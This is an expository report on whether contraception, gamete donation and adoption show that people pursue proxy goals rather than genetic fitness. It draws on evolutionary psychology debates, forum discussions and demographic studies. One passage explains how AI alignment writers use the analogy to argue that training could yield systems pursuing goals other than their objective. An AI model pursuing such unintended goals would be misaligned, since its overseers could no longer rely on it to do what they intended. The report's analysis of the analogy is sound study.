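# Contraception, gamete donation and adoption as evidence that people pursue proxies for genetic fitness

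## Natural selection, genetic fitness and what people want

Evolutionary psychologists study the human mind as a product of natural selection. They often point out that people do many things that leave them with fewer genetic descendants than they could have had. People use contraception, they seldom donate sperm or eggs to others who would raise the resulting children, and some adopt unrelated children. Evolutionary psychologists infer that people want sex, pleasure, status and children, which once led to genetic descendants, rather than genetic descendants as such. Since about 2007, writers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) have used the same examples in their own arguments. The inference depends on a few biological terms with exact meanings, and using them loosely can easily lead to mistakes.

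### Genes, fitness and Hamilton's rule

In everyday biology, a gene is a stretch of DNA, but in arguments about selection the word usually means something narrower, a heritable difference between members of a population. Suppose some people carry a variant that makes sugar taste slightly better. If they leave more children on average than people without it, the variant becomes more common. *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), by the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, notes that once everybody has the variant, it no longer makes a difference between people and so no longer counts in calculations of selection.

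The narrow sense also explains why biologists count a woman's sister as one-half related to her and a chimpanzee as unrelated, even though chimpanzees share some 95 per cent of human genes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explains in his essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) that relatedness concerns the variation within a population. Any gene variant that sets a woman apart from other people has a one-in-two chance of also appearing in her sister.

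The fitness of a heritable variant is the expected number of surviving offspring its bearers leave, compared with bearers of the alternatives. The definition uses the expected number because chance affects the actual one. If lightning kills a man at twenty, his death is not evidence that his genes were worse than his brother's. For this reason Tooby and Cosmides assign fitness to heritable designs and not to individuals, though biologists often speak of an individual's fitness as shorthand.

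A variant can spread by another route besides its bearer's own children. Siblings, nieces and cousins may well carry the same variant, so one that leads its bearer to help them can gain ground even if the help costs the bearer offspring. Inclusive fitness covers both routes. It is an individual's effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and through help to relatives, counting each relative in proportion to relatedness. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when helping pays:

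c < r × b

Here c is the expected number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the expected number the relative gains. The coefficient of relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the relative has inherited the same rare variant from a shared ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

The rule follows from counting copies of a gene variant. Suppose a rare variant makes its bearer likely to help a sister, and the bearer has c fewer children as a result. Each of those children would have had a one-in-two chance of inheriting the variant, so it loses c/2 copies. The sister carries the variant with probability r. If she does, each of her b extra children has a one-in-two chance of inheriting it, so the variant gains rb/2 copies on average. It spreads when rb/2 is larger than c/2. A variant that leads its bearer to have one fewer child therefore spreads if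 the help lets a sister raise more than two extra children, or a cousin more than eight. For a stranger r is zero, so no benefit is large enough unless the stranger helps in return.

Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, treat Hamilton's rule as a constraint on any mind that selection could produce, on this planet or another. The rule determines which dispositions towards kin can spread. It does not describe how people reason, since they were fond of their siblings long before it was published in 1964.

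### Where a drive comes from and what it is for

The rest of this report depends on the distinction between why a desire evolved and what the person who has it wants. The taste for sugar is an example. It evolved because calories were scarce, and people who liked sweet fruit ate more of it and left more children, on average, than people who did not. But a child who reaches for an apple wants something sweet and has no hidden desire for grandchildren.

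Yudkowsky's companion essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), distinguishes both of these from the drive's current effects. In a rich country, a taste for sugar may lead someone to eat chocolate, gain excess weight, go on fewer dates and have fewer children. The taste became universal because it once had the opposite effect, and this reversal has not weakened it.

Sweetness is thus a proxy goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake that was reliably linked, in the past, to what the process shaping the agent selected for. The word "proxy" can mislead, because it suggests a means to an end. The goal is a proxy only from the biologist's point of view, and the person who has it sees it as one of the things worth having. Someone who eats porridge only to keep her strength up will stop if she learns that it weakens her, whereas someone who likes sugar may decide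 to eat less of it on a doctor's advice but will still like it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the same point in a 1997 article for the magazine Discover. He warned readers not to mistake the metaphorical "goals" of genes for people's deepest and most hidden motives. His best example was parental love. A disposition to love one's children spread because it helped the children, who carry copies of the genes behind it. Selection for gene copies can produce a parent who cares about the child for its own sake, so the love need not be selfish or a cover for some interest in genes.

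### Why desires follow cues

One can imagine natural selection instead producing an explicit fitness maximiser, an agent that represents its own genetic fitness as a goal and looks for any way to raise it. Cosmides and Tooby asked how such an agent would make everyday decisions. It needs a measure of success, so they gave it a simple one, the number of grandchildren it has by the end of its life. They then considered an easy problem, whether it should eat fruit or faeces.

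An agent trying to maximize its genetic fitness cannot live two lives and compare them. If it tries one diet, the result arrives two generations too late and is mixed with the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime. Watching the neighbours helps little because their results are just as mixed, and imitating them helps only if they have already solved the problem. When a tiger charges, the agent has to choose among an unlimited number of possible acts and has no time to estimate how each would affect its fitness. The agent also can't learn from a single kind of error, since having sex with a brother is a mistake and refusing to help him is often one too.

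An organism can guide its behaviour in the moment by cues, which are things it can sense now that correlated with fitness in the past, such as sweetness. Selection could similarly tie desire to the sight of a healthy body, pleasure to touch, and tenderness to holding a small infant, because under ancestral conditions these correlated often enough with having surviving children. An organism shaped this way is an adaptation-executer, which acts on the drives and habits selection built into its ancestors, whether or not they still raise fitness.

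Tooby and Cosmides go further and argue that the idea of an all-purpose fitness maximiser is incoherent. A cue that predicts one outcome in one environment can predict the opposite in another, so a rule meant to work in every possible environment could not rely on any cue. This is right about an agent that starts with no knowledge and must succeed everywhere, but it does not rule out a person who has read Hamilton, knows how conception works, and resolves to have as many genetic descendants as possible.

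*Thou Art Godshatter* allows that a creature that plans purely for reproduction is possible in principle, and gives historical reasons why none evolved. Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, so for almost all of human evolution no brain contained the idea, and no mutation could have attached a desire to it. Animals had been learning from rewards such as food and sex for millions of years before any of them could reason about remote consequences. When our ancestors gained that ability, they used it to get more of the same rewards. Rebuilding their motives around an abstraction would have required redesigning the whole system at once, which selection does not do because it accumulates small changes.

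A drive that responds to a cue works only while the cue still indicates what it did when the drive evolved. Evolutionary mismatch is a difference between present conditions and those in which a drive evolved, so that the drive no longer has its old effect. Saccharin, for example, tastes sweet like sugar but provides no nourishment. Tooby and Cosmides discuss another example from the Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups and later showed no sexual interest in one another. They attribute this to a mechanism that treats closeness in early childhood as a sign of kinship. That sign was reliable among foragers but not in communal nurseries, so the children of the kibbutz passed over some suitable partners.

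Tooby and Cosmides use "ancestral conditions" to mean a statistical composite of the surroundings in which a particular adaptation evolved, rather than a place or a date. The composite gives most weight to whatever was common and mattered most to fitness. The eye and the capacity for language therefore have somewhat different ancestral conditions, but for human psychology in general Tooby and Cosmides accept "Pleistocene", the long period of foraging that ended about 10,000 years ago.

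Mismatch is also a claim about individual drives rather than total reproduction. The human population grew from about five million to five billion in the ten thousand years before 1990. Tooby and Cosmides attribute this growth to better food production and public health, and observe that it could have occurred even if any number of drives no longer raised fitness as they once did. Evolutionary psychologists therefore distinguish between two similar terms, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* defines as follows: a trait is an *adaptation* if it exists because it raised fitness in the past, and *adaptive* if it raises fitness now.

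### How the list of examples arose

The examples come from a dispute among Darwinians. Many of the researchers who applied evolutionary theory to human behaviour in the 1970s and 1980s held some form of the adaptive-behaviour view, which claims that people's behaviour still tends to maximise fitness under their conditions, whatever they consciously want. Austin Hughes was among those who put it very strongly, writing in 1987 that human beings can read their social situation, determine which strategy will maximise their inclusive fitness, and adopt it.

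Tooby and Cosmides quoted him to disagree with him, and the anthropologist Donald Symons, their colleague at Santa Barbara, agreed with them. Symons (1990) argued in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that studies of whether present behaviour is adaptive neither test hypotheses about the design of the mind nor suggest new ones.

In the same year Tooby and Cosmides drew up an early version of the list. It includes recreational drugs, pornography, gambling, voting, romance novels, adopting nonrelatives and doing evolutionary biology. A page later they mention contraception and the Hutterites, a North American religious community whose families average more than ten children. The Hutterites had shown that people could have far more children than their neighbours did, but hardly anyone had followed their example.

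Pinker brought the argument to a general readership in his Discover article, crediting the three researchers at Santa Barbara. His examples include contraception, the adoption of unrelated children, vows of celibacy, heroin use and climbing the corporate ladder. He acknowledged a few exceptions, among them a fertility doctor who inseminated patients with his own semen and the donors to a sperm bank for Nobel Prize winners. Pinker thus treats sperm donation as the eccentric behavior of a few people, while others think the puzzle is why most people don't donate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, for example, lists people's reluctance to give sperm or eggs to cryobanks alongside their use of contraceptives.

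Yudkowsky took up the argument in two 2007 essays. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, he borrowed the term in the title from a 1992 chapter by Tooby and Cosmides and used only sugar and chocolate as examples. He turned to birth control in *Thou Art Godshatter*, observing that people feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms and that sex is no less pleasurable when it cannot lead to conception.

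Writers on AI took up these examples because training resembles natural selection in one respect. A score, the training objective, determines which variants of a system survive, and nobody writes the goal into the system directly. If selection for fitness produced people who use contraception, training might likewise produce a system that pursues goals other than its training objective, which is called inner misalignment.

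Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the analogy its best-known form in June 2022. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he describes apes that eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good, and that could not possibly do either out of concern for their genes. When their descendants became able to reason about genetic fitness, they did not make it their goal, and invented condoms instead. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, published that October, he writes that people regularly trade fitness away for other things they value, a claim he hopes is uncontroversial.

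Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the theme in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Huntington (2026), in a medical journal review, describes as a call for action against the risk from artificial superintelligence. The book's online supplement discusses gamete donation the most. Donors give sperm or eggs so that other people can have and raise a child who is genetically the donor's. The page *A lot of people want kids* notes that people compete far more for promotions and Ivy League places than for the chance to donate, and that gamete banks pay donors. If people were explicitly maximising fitness, one would expect donors to pay the banks. The page also mentions falling birth rates, and that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children, although they had every opportunity.

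## What the examples must show to count as evidence

Commenters on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* also discussed the fact that sperm banks pay donors rather than charging them. TekhneMakre thought this was about as blatant as evidence gets. Martin Randall had looked into it and was less sure. He pointed out that banks reject most applicants, and that a donor who has to abstain from orgasm between regular donations will find it harder to meet a partner. Randall still counted the example as evidence, though "not quite the slam dunk" it first appears to be. TekhneMakre agreed that these were good points but said the example still felt like a slam dunk.

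They could not get much further, because neither had said what the example needs to show.

### Four premises

One can put any of the examples into the same form:

1. Some option would raise a person's inclusive fitness.
2. The person knows of the option and can take it.
3. The costs of taking it do not cancel the gain.
4. The person declines.

It follows that raising fitness is not the person's goal, or at least that some other goal outweighs it. A man may, for example, care a good deal about having descendants but care even more about his free time. Soares claims only that people regularly give up fitness for other things, which is compatible with fitness being one of the things they want. To show that someone doesn't want it at all, an example must show them passing up a way to raise it that is so easy that even a mild wish for descendants would have led them to take it.

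It is often hard to tell whether an option raises fitness, because fitness depends on what becomes of the children as well as how many are born. A woman who uses contraception to space her births may have more children survive infancy than a neighbour who does not, in which case she has not given up any fitness. Shoshannah Tekofsky, who disputed Soares's claim in the same discussion, said she knew people who make every major decision with the quality and quantity of their offspring in mind, such as waiting for a fitter partner or improving their finances or health first. A commenter called tailcalled answered that modern societies are so safe that children survive without much effort, and that parents therefore invest far more in each child than fitness would justify.

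Rob Bensinger suggested a test that doesn't depend on who is right about the numbers. Suppose that making your children poorer, less happy or less psychologically stable would lead them to have more children of their own. A parent who was maximising fitness would seriously consider doing it. If the idea revolts you, you care about your children's happiness for its own sake.

People must also know about the option they are passing up. A farmer in 1700 could not have declined to donate sperm, because sperm banks did not exist. He had never heard of inclusive genetic fitness either, but he hardly needed the concept. James Payor, another commenter under Soares's post, thought that our ancestors had some sense of the multitude of their descendants and the power of their family. Anyone with that rough idea can understand what a sperm bank does.

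A man whom a sperm bank turns away has not declined to donate, so his case is not evidence about his goals. The case of a man who never enquired is harder to judge. TekhneMakre asked what fraction of men have even had their sperm tested, which is a fair question, because a man who wanted descendants above all else would find out. His not knowing is therefore weak evidence about his goals if he could have found out with a phone call, and no evidence if he had no way to find out.

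The drawbacks of a choice cause the most confusion, because people don't measure them by their effect on fitness. Someone whose only goal was fitness would care about money because it helps feed children and attract partners, and about embarrassment only if it made such things harder. A man who refuses to donate sperm because it would be tedious and slightly humiliating has a perfectly good reason, but it shows that fitness isn't his only goal, since he is giving up descendants to avoid tedium. If he refuses because his wife would leave him, he is citing a loss of fitness, and one has to estimate its size.

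Ben Pace's example under the same post shows how such an estimate might work. A woman could have most of her eggs removed and find or pay other women to carry them, and Pace guessed that many women could have 50 to 100 children this way. Tekofsky objected that society would turn on anyone who tried it. The surrogates would face condemnation and perhaps prosecution, and other people might shun the children long after their mother had died. This backlash would reduce her fitness, but if she would otherwise have two children and the scheme gave her fifty more, it would have to destroy about 96 per cent of her children's prospects of reproducing before she came out behind. A better objection is that most women could not afford the scheme or find enough willing surrogates, but then they don't really have the option.

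Finally, the person has to decline the choice that would best serve their genetic fitness. Tekofsky argued that someone who knows the best choice but is too frightened to make it may still be an optimiser, because fear limits the options a person has. This argument has some merit, but people overcome their fear of surgery to have their noses straightened. If they never overcome it for the sake of having descendants, that is some evidence about what they want.

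It is also unsafe to infer that people pursue fitness because they accept something that raises it. In her 2022 essay *Some humans are fitness maximizers*, Tekofsky imagined a pill that makes people crave exactly the foods that keep them in peak health, and expected that most people would take it. She later withdrew the essay's claim and added *Deprecated* to its title. One commenter said they would take the pill because they were trying to lose weight and had little willpower, and that having more children had not crossed their mind. People accept many things that raise their fitness because they like those things anyway, so the argument relies on cases where people refuse something that would raise their fitness.

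### The rival hypotheses

A refusal is evidence for one account of human motives only if it is less likely under some other account. There are at least three competing kinds of account.

One account is that the person explicitly tries to maximise their genetic fitness. Hardly anyone argues that this describes most people, though Tekofsky argued for a while that it describes some.

The adaptive-behaviour view is a more serious rival, because it makes no claim about what people consciously want. Alexander (1990), a zoologist, wrote that people may be seeking something several steps removed from reproduction. They may want status, which may go with power, power with wealth, and wealth with the resources that reproduction requires. They may not consciously want reproductive success, and may even deny "vehemently" that it is a goal. Neither a refusal nor a denial is therefore strong evidence against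 this view, as long as what people do seek still tends to raise their fitness.

Evidence against the adaptive-behaviour view has to come from results across many people. *Social versus reproductive success* (1986) describes the basic postulate of sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of evolution, as the claim that individuals use favourable conditions to increase their genetic representation in the next generation. In modern urban societies, however, people with more wealth and success seemed to have fewer children. The exceptions were those who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising. Sociobiologists had mostly cited these people in support of the postulate.

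Some evolutionary work on fertility does not need such a strong assumption. Sear (2015), in *Evolutionary Contributions to the Study of Human Fertility*, assures demographers that evolutionary explanations do not assume all human behaviour is hardwired.

The remaining accounts say that people want one or more proxy goals, and the proxies differ a good deal in what they lead one to expect:

- Someone who wants sex has no objection to contraception and no particular interest in sperm banks.
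- Someone who wants to raise children will stop using contraception at some point, may well adopt, and gains nothing from a donation that gives another family a child to raise.
- Someone who wants genetic parenthood, meaning to be the source of a child's genes, should find donation attractive and adoption a poor substitute.
- Someone who wants status will do whatever other people admire, which might be a large family in one town and a law partnership in another.

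Most people presumably want several of these at once, some more strongly than others. Distinguishing them is still useful, because writers often go straight from "people are not maximising fitness" to claiming that people pursue a favourite proxy, even though the examples may not support that claim.

### One refusal, in invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the point. A healthy man learns that a nearby clinic would accept his sperm, that donating would be almost no burden to him, and that the children would grow up in good homes, but he refuses. Before learning of his refusal, we give each of six hypotheses about him a probability of one in six. We then multiply each probability by the chance that such a man would refuse if that hypothesis were true, and rescale the results to add up to 100 per cent.

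| Hypothesis | Chance of refusing | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit fitness maximiser | 2% | 16.7% | 0.5% |
| Adaptive-behaviour view | 90% | 16.7% | 20.8% |
| Wants sex | 95% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Wants to raise children | 95% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Wants genetic parenthood | 60% | 16.7% | 13.9% |
| Wants status | 90% | 16.7% | 20.8% |

The refusal is 45 times as likely under the adaptive-behaviour view as under the explicit-maximiser hypothesis, which this likelihood ratio almost rules out. The refusal is equally likely whether people want sex or want to raise children, so it is not evidence for either of those hypotheses over the other. The hypothesis that people want genetic parenthood becomes slightly less likely but remains plausible.

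The calculation also shows how little we learn when a premise fails. If the man had never heard of the clinic and had no easy way to learn of it, even an explicit maximiser in his position would probably not donate. We therefore raise the probability that a maximiser would not donate from 2 to 90 per cent. The probability that the man is an explicit maximiser then goes from 16.7 to only 17.3 per cent.

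Telling the proxies apart takes a different kind of observation. Suppose the same man and his wife later spend years on fertility treatment when they could have adopted. Suppose also that this is 70 per cent likely if he wants genetic parenthood and 20 per cent likely if he wants to raise children. After the refusal, genetic parenthood was the less likely of these two motives, but it is now a little over twice as likely as the other.

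One man's refusal tells us only about him, so a claim about people in general needs evidence that a great many people refused the same option when they really had it.

### Symons and Turke on counting children

Symons and the anthropologist Paul Turke had already debated much of this in a 1990 issue of the journal *Ethology and Sociobiology*. Turke defended the study of whether people behave adaptively, Symons attacked it, and Turke replied in *Just do it*.

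According to Symons, Turke held that researchers who measured reproductive success had been trying all along to understand the mechanisms of the mind. Turke was especially interested in consciousness, which he saw as an ability to imagine how events might go, using information from more specialised mechanisms. He thought it had evolved to deal with the new social situations that culture keeps producing. If so, it makes sense to ask how far people's behaviour stays adaptive when their surroundings change, since this would indicate how flexible the mechanism is. Turke also accepted that behaviour could go "off track" in some novel environments. A year earlier, he had suggested that families shrank in modern societies partly because couples lost touch with relatives who might once have helped with the children.

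Symons replied that counting offspring is a poor way to find out how anything works. The lens of the eye focuses light on the retina, and its structure shows that this is its function. Comparing the family sizes of people with good and bad eyesight would add nothing. The counts can even mislead. If fever helps to fight infection, people with the highest fevers may still have fewer children than people with no fever, because they caught the disease and the others didn't.

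His best example is deliberately silly. People who step out of the way of oncoming trucks probably have more children, on average, than people who don't. Knowing this doesn't help us at all to understand how they see the truck or decide to move.

Turke and Symons also disagreed over the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people. The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon had found that Yanomamö men who had killed had more children than men of the same age who had not. Turke took this as support for the idea that men are built to seek a reputation for fierceness where conditions favour it. Symons pointed out that Chagnon had measured killing, not reputation, and that the correlation was consistent with almost any psychology behind it. Chagnon himself had assumed only that people copy successful strategies and pursue what their culture esteems, neither of which is specific to violence.

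Symons then turned to family size and made much the same point about ordinary couples that Tooby and Cosmides made with the Hutterites. People in industrial societies know they could have far more children, because they see couples much like themselves, with ordinary incomes, who choose to have very large families.

If a large number of children reveals nothing about the design of the mind, as Symons argues, then Symons must also accept that a small number reveals nothing. This defeats a common version of the argument, because people cannot infer from a falling birth rate that parents want something other than descendants. A low birth rate does count against the claim that people behave adaptively, because that claim is about results, but it is no better than Chagnon's figures as evidence about motives.

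Symons's remark about large families concerns what people choose when they know the alternative, so it meets the requirement of knowledge. Because the large families have ordinary incomes, it also partly meets the requirement about costs. It does not show whether the children of those families have as many children themselves.

Symons also complained that his opponents typically responded to harmful behaviour, such as smoking among the Efe, by looking for some hidden way in which it might raise fitness. The Efe are foragers in the Ituri Forest of central Africa. About half the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, which had reached them only recently. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk home again for enough to last them twelve hours. Smoking ruined their health and left the men poorer and so less likely to obtain wives. Symons's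 complaint applies to anyone who tries to save a hypothesis when people refuse to behave as it predicts.

With enough ingenuity, one can always find a hidden benefit to genetic fitness in what people do. Alex Flint made a similar point in the discussion of Soares's post, writing that our behaviour can be explained in so many ways that almost anyone can present themselves as an optimiser of almost anything. A hidden benefit should count only if somebody can say how large it is and how to check it.

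### What counts as a maximiser

Tekofsky gave up her claim because of a question about what "optimiser" means. Soares had asked his readers whether they would agree to die and have their atoms made into something that spread their genes as effectively as possible. In *Deprecated*, she answers that she would not, calls herself a mediocre optimiser of fitness, and says this was when she noticed she no longer knew what an optimiser was.

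In the strictest sense, a maximiser is an agent that gets the best possible result. No human being has ever done so, and neither has any chess program that later lost to a better one. One of Tekofsky's commenters asked whether we should then say that the losing program was not a maximiser of chess victories, even though it had no other aim. If we do, people trivially fail to maximise fitness, and we don't need the example of sperm banks to show it.

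In a looser sense, an optimiser is an agent that does its best within its limits. Tekofsky's sense was looser still. She noted that in ordinary speech we say a student is optimising for grades if she studies at every spare moment, even if she keeps one evening a week for her boyfriend. But judging by effort alone excuses too much. Tekofsky had told Bensinger that richer parents who have few children may overestimate what they gain by investing more in each one, which would make them poor optimisers but still optimisers. If any failure can count as a mistake, no refusal to reproduce can be evidence that people aren't optimising for fitness.

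Another reply to *Deprecated* proposed a more useful standard, which is whether the person keeps searching, inventively and without a fixed endpoint, for further ways to increase what they are said to pursue. People will take an obvious chance to have another child, and they will certainly stop a rock from hitting the child they have, but they mostly don't try to think up new ways to spread their genes. The same commenter considered the excuse that such thinking is too much work. That may have been true in ancestral conditions, which would explain why selection never favoured people who did it, but it isn't plausible once sperm banks exist.

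Thomas Kwa, commenting under Soares's post, gave examples of what a search would find. A woman who wanted to maximise her inclusive fitness could donate eggs, look for ways around the limits on donation, and get her male relatives to donate sperm. Even the fertility doctors who secretly used their own semen did not try obvious options like these.

The sensible standard combines the search with an allowance for human limits, and the commenter with the chess example described how to apply it. A person's response to better information is much stronger evidence of what he wants than his first plan. The commenter's example is a man of average intelligence who supposedly cares only about reproduction and spends his nights seducing strangers. He then learns that donating to a sperm clinic would produce many more babies. If he immediately gives up sex and saves his sperm for the clinic, he is a maximiser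 whose earlier plan was merely stupid. If he would rather go on as before, he wants some mixture of babies and pleasure.

Tekofsky's own experience is a harder case. She wrote that during her first pregnancy she began to feel that she was part of an organism extending over generations, and that her own survival mattered less than that of her bloodline. This sounds like a concern for genetic fitness. A commenter replied that a fitness maximiser would have felt the same way before the pregnancy, towards her cousins and their children, only less strongly in proportion to relatedness. Pregnancy seems to have triggered the feeling, which is how one would expect a mother's love for her children to work. The reply is good because it identifies a point on which the two hypotheses differ.

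She had also predicted in her essay that, in a constant environment, most people would become fitness maximisers within a few generations. She may be right that people who want children for their own sake will become more common, but that would happen because selection favours traits that lead to more reproduction. As the replies pointed out, it would not be evidence about the goals of anyone alive today.

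### A checklist

For contraception, gamete donation and adoption alike, the evidence depends on the answers to six questions:

1. Would the option have raised the person's inclusive fitness, allowing for what becomes of the children and for effects on relatives?
2. Did the person know of it, or could they easily have found out, and would anyone have let them take it?
3. Which of the costs are costs in fitness, and are they smaller than the gain?
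4. Did the person turn the option down, and would they still do so if somebody explained what it would do for their fitness?
5. Which of the rival hypotheses made the refusal unlikely, and which would have led us to expect it anyway?
6. How many people have had the same option and refused it?

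## Contraception: sex without conception

Before people could reliably prevent pregnancy, a healthy young couple who had sex often would usually have a child before long. A heritable desire for sex could therefore spread even among people who gave no thought to descendants or did not know that sex caused pregnancy. With contraception, a couple can have the pleasure and closeness that this desire makes them want without the pregnancies that caused it to spread.

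In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky uses people's lack of instinctive revulsion at condoms to argue that the sex drive doesn't depend on whether conception is possible. This is weak evidence on its own, because condoms are too recent for people to have evolved a disgust at them. His other example, oral sex, is better because it needs no technology. Sex during pregnancy and after menopause is better still, because people have always been able to have it, and they enjoy it even though it can't lead to conception. Such sex may well have raised fitness in another way, by keeping couples together, but the pleasure still doesn't depend on the chance of a child.

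All this concerns a drive, and someone with an undiscriminating sex drive could still deliberately aim to have descendants. A creature that cared only about reproduction might have protected sex to keep a useful partner, or to put off a birth until there was more food, so Yudkowsky seems too quick to suppose that it would not bother with sex that involved birth control. Whether a couple's use of condoms is evidence against their having such a goal therefore depends on how many children they would otherwise have had, and what would have become of them.

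Robert Wright's book *The Moral Animal* (1994) adds a second proxy, love for children once they are born. In a passage that the economics website Econlib quotes as the standard reply to the puzzle of contraception, Wright says that people are "designed to love sex and then to love the consequences", and that selection did not rely mainly on an overwhelming conscious desire for children. Together, the two proxies would lead people to have children and raise them without having to want a baby in advance. Wright thinks this arrangement faltered only when contraceptive technology came along.

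### How many people use it

Contraception is by far the most common of the three examples. In 2021, about 966 million women aged 15 to 49, roughly half of all women that age, were using contraception, according to *World Family Planning 2022*, a report by the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs. Of these, 219 million relied on female sterilisation, 208 million on male condoms, 161 million on intra-uterine devices and 150 million on the pill.

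In a later policy brief, UN DESA (2025) estimates that the number of women using modern methods rose from 552 million in 1994 to 871 million in 2024, while average births per woman fell from 2.9 to 2.2. More than 250 million other women wanted to avoid pregnancy but were not using a modern method, so the number of users understates how many people would rather not conceive.

Some of these women had little say in whether they used contraception. In the 69 countries with data, nearly one woman in ten has no choice about it. Most of the others presumably use it because they or their partners want to, and nearly all of them know that it prevents pregnancy. Contraception therefore easily meets the requirements of knowledge and access, which some of the other cases may not meet. It is less clear whether these people are giving up any fitness.

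### When fewer births leave more descendants

Spacing births might leave a couple with more surviving children, as the example of the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert shows. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* (2025) reports that !Kung mothers carry their children for longer in areas with many predators, and so postpone the next conception. A mother who had to carry two small children at once might lose one of them.

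There is also evidence of such a trade-off in farming societies. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) followed three generations of Finns from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before health care and a freer economy improved living standards. Using registers that local clergymen were required by law to keep, they found evidence that women traded the number of their children against the children's quality, where "quality" means the children's chances of surviving and having children of their own.

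A small model shows how far this argument can go. Let n be the number of children a couple have, and s(n) the chance that each child survives to reproduce. The number of descendants who matter for fitness is then

n × s(n)

Suppose that each birth lowers every child's chance of survival in the family by ten percentage points, so that s(n) = 1 − 0.1n. The figures are invented, but the general shape is right.

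| Children born | Chance for each child | Surviving descendants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In these conditions, couples leave the most surviving descendants by having five children. A couple who would otherwise have had eight would gain almost one surviving descendant by using contraception after the fifth, so we would expect a fitness maximiser to space and limit births. But a couple who stop at two leave no more surviving descendants than a couple who have eight.

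Two would be the best number of children only if each birth lowered every child's chance of surviving and reproducing by more than 20 percentage points, instead of ten. More than two in five of the children in two-child families would then fail to survive and reproduce. One child would be best only if each birth lowered that chance by more than 33 points.

The same test works without assuming a linear relationship. A second child adds to the total unless its arrival cuts the prospects of every child in the family by more than half. The threshold is a third for a third child and only a sixth for a sixth, which is why the argument from quality is plausible for large families and much less so for small ones.

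In rich countries nearly all children survive, so a disadvantage this large would have to take another form. Perhaps the children of small families get a better education and more money, pass these on, and have more descendants several generations later. Researchers have built mathematical models in which this happens. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that many early studies of the question were theoretical and did not look at what people do.

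### A Swedish cohort and its descendants

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested the idea directly in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. Earlier tests had followed families for only one generation, in samples such as men approached at service stations, American military personnel and German physicians. Goodman and colleagues began with every live birth at the Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. They excluded a few hundred people who could not be traced or had emigrated, which left a cohort of 13,672. They then used Swedish national registers to find all the cohort's biological descendants born by the end of 2009, by which time the grandchildren's generation was practically complete.

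Small families did help children succeed socially and economically. People who grew up in families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher, and family incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, than those from families with seven or more. They were also much more likely to go to university. The advantage was greatest in families that were already well off, and a smaller advantage remained two generations later.

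Having a small family did not lead to more descendants. The grandchildren and great-grandchildren of parents with small families were no more likely to survive to 16 or to marry, and they did not have more children. Large families lost more of their children in the first generation, but not enough to offset the larger number born.

Goodman and colleagues compared whole family lines using a measure that covered several generations at once. They estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, given the descendant's age, sex and existing children. They multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member, which is one-half for a child, one-quarter for a grandchild and so on, and added up the results. A granddaughter who could expect 1.6 more children would add 0.4 to her grandparent's score, while a 70-year-old son would add almost nothing to his parent's.

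For cohort members from both richer and poorer homes, the scores rose in practically a straight line with the number of children, even among the largest families. The correlation between a person's number of children and the score was 0.84. If quality made up for quantity, people with a middling number of children would have had the highest scores. Cohort members had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than the number that would have maximised their fitness.

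The study was observational, and people who choose to have six children may differ from people who choose two, for example by being healthier or having relatives nearby who help. The straight line therefore doesn't prove that an average couple with two children would have gained as much from having four. But stopping at two could only have been best if a third child cut the prospects of all three by more than a third, which would be a very large effect for these differences to hide. The cohort also comes from one part of a country with an unusually generous welfare state, and the score leaves out any help people gave their nieces and nephews. Even so, the result is strong evidence against the adaptive-behaviour view of small families.

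Goodman and colleagues also discuss a possible explanation for small families. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed that people evolved to strive for wealth and status, and to balance the number of their children against them, because wealth and status used to predict whether children would survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on a child's schooling, but doing so no longer gives them more grandchildren. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, which compares evolutionary hypotheses about low fertility, classes Kaplan's as one in which low fertility is not adaptive.

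Families in rural Aragón, in Spain, seem to have made a similar trade-off when birth rates there first fell. *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data* finds that parents who stopped having children early had children who were taller on average at age 21. Shorter parents were more likely to stop early, possibly because they had less money. The added height was good for the children, but it doesn't by itself mean that their parents had more grandchildren.

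### Status and potential conceptions

Contraception might also explain why successful men in rich countries did not seem to have more children than other men, an observation that had embarrassed sociobiologists in the 1980s. In *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, Pérusse (1993) measured social status, number of children and frequency of sex in a representative sample of French-Canadian men. He used the frequency of sex to estimate potential fertility, roughly the number of children a man might have fathered without birth control.

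Status did not correlate with the number of children the men actually had, but it accounted for as much as 62 per cent of the variation in potential fertility. Pérusse concluded that high-status men would have had substantially more children without two novel conditions, contraception and monogamy.

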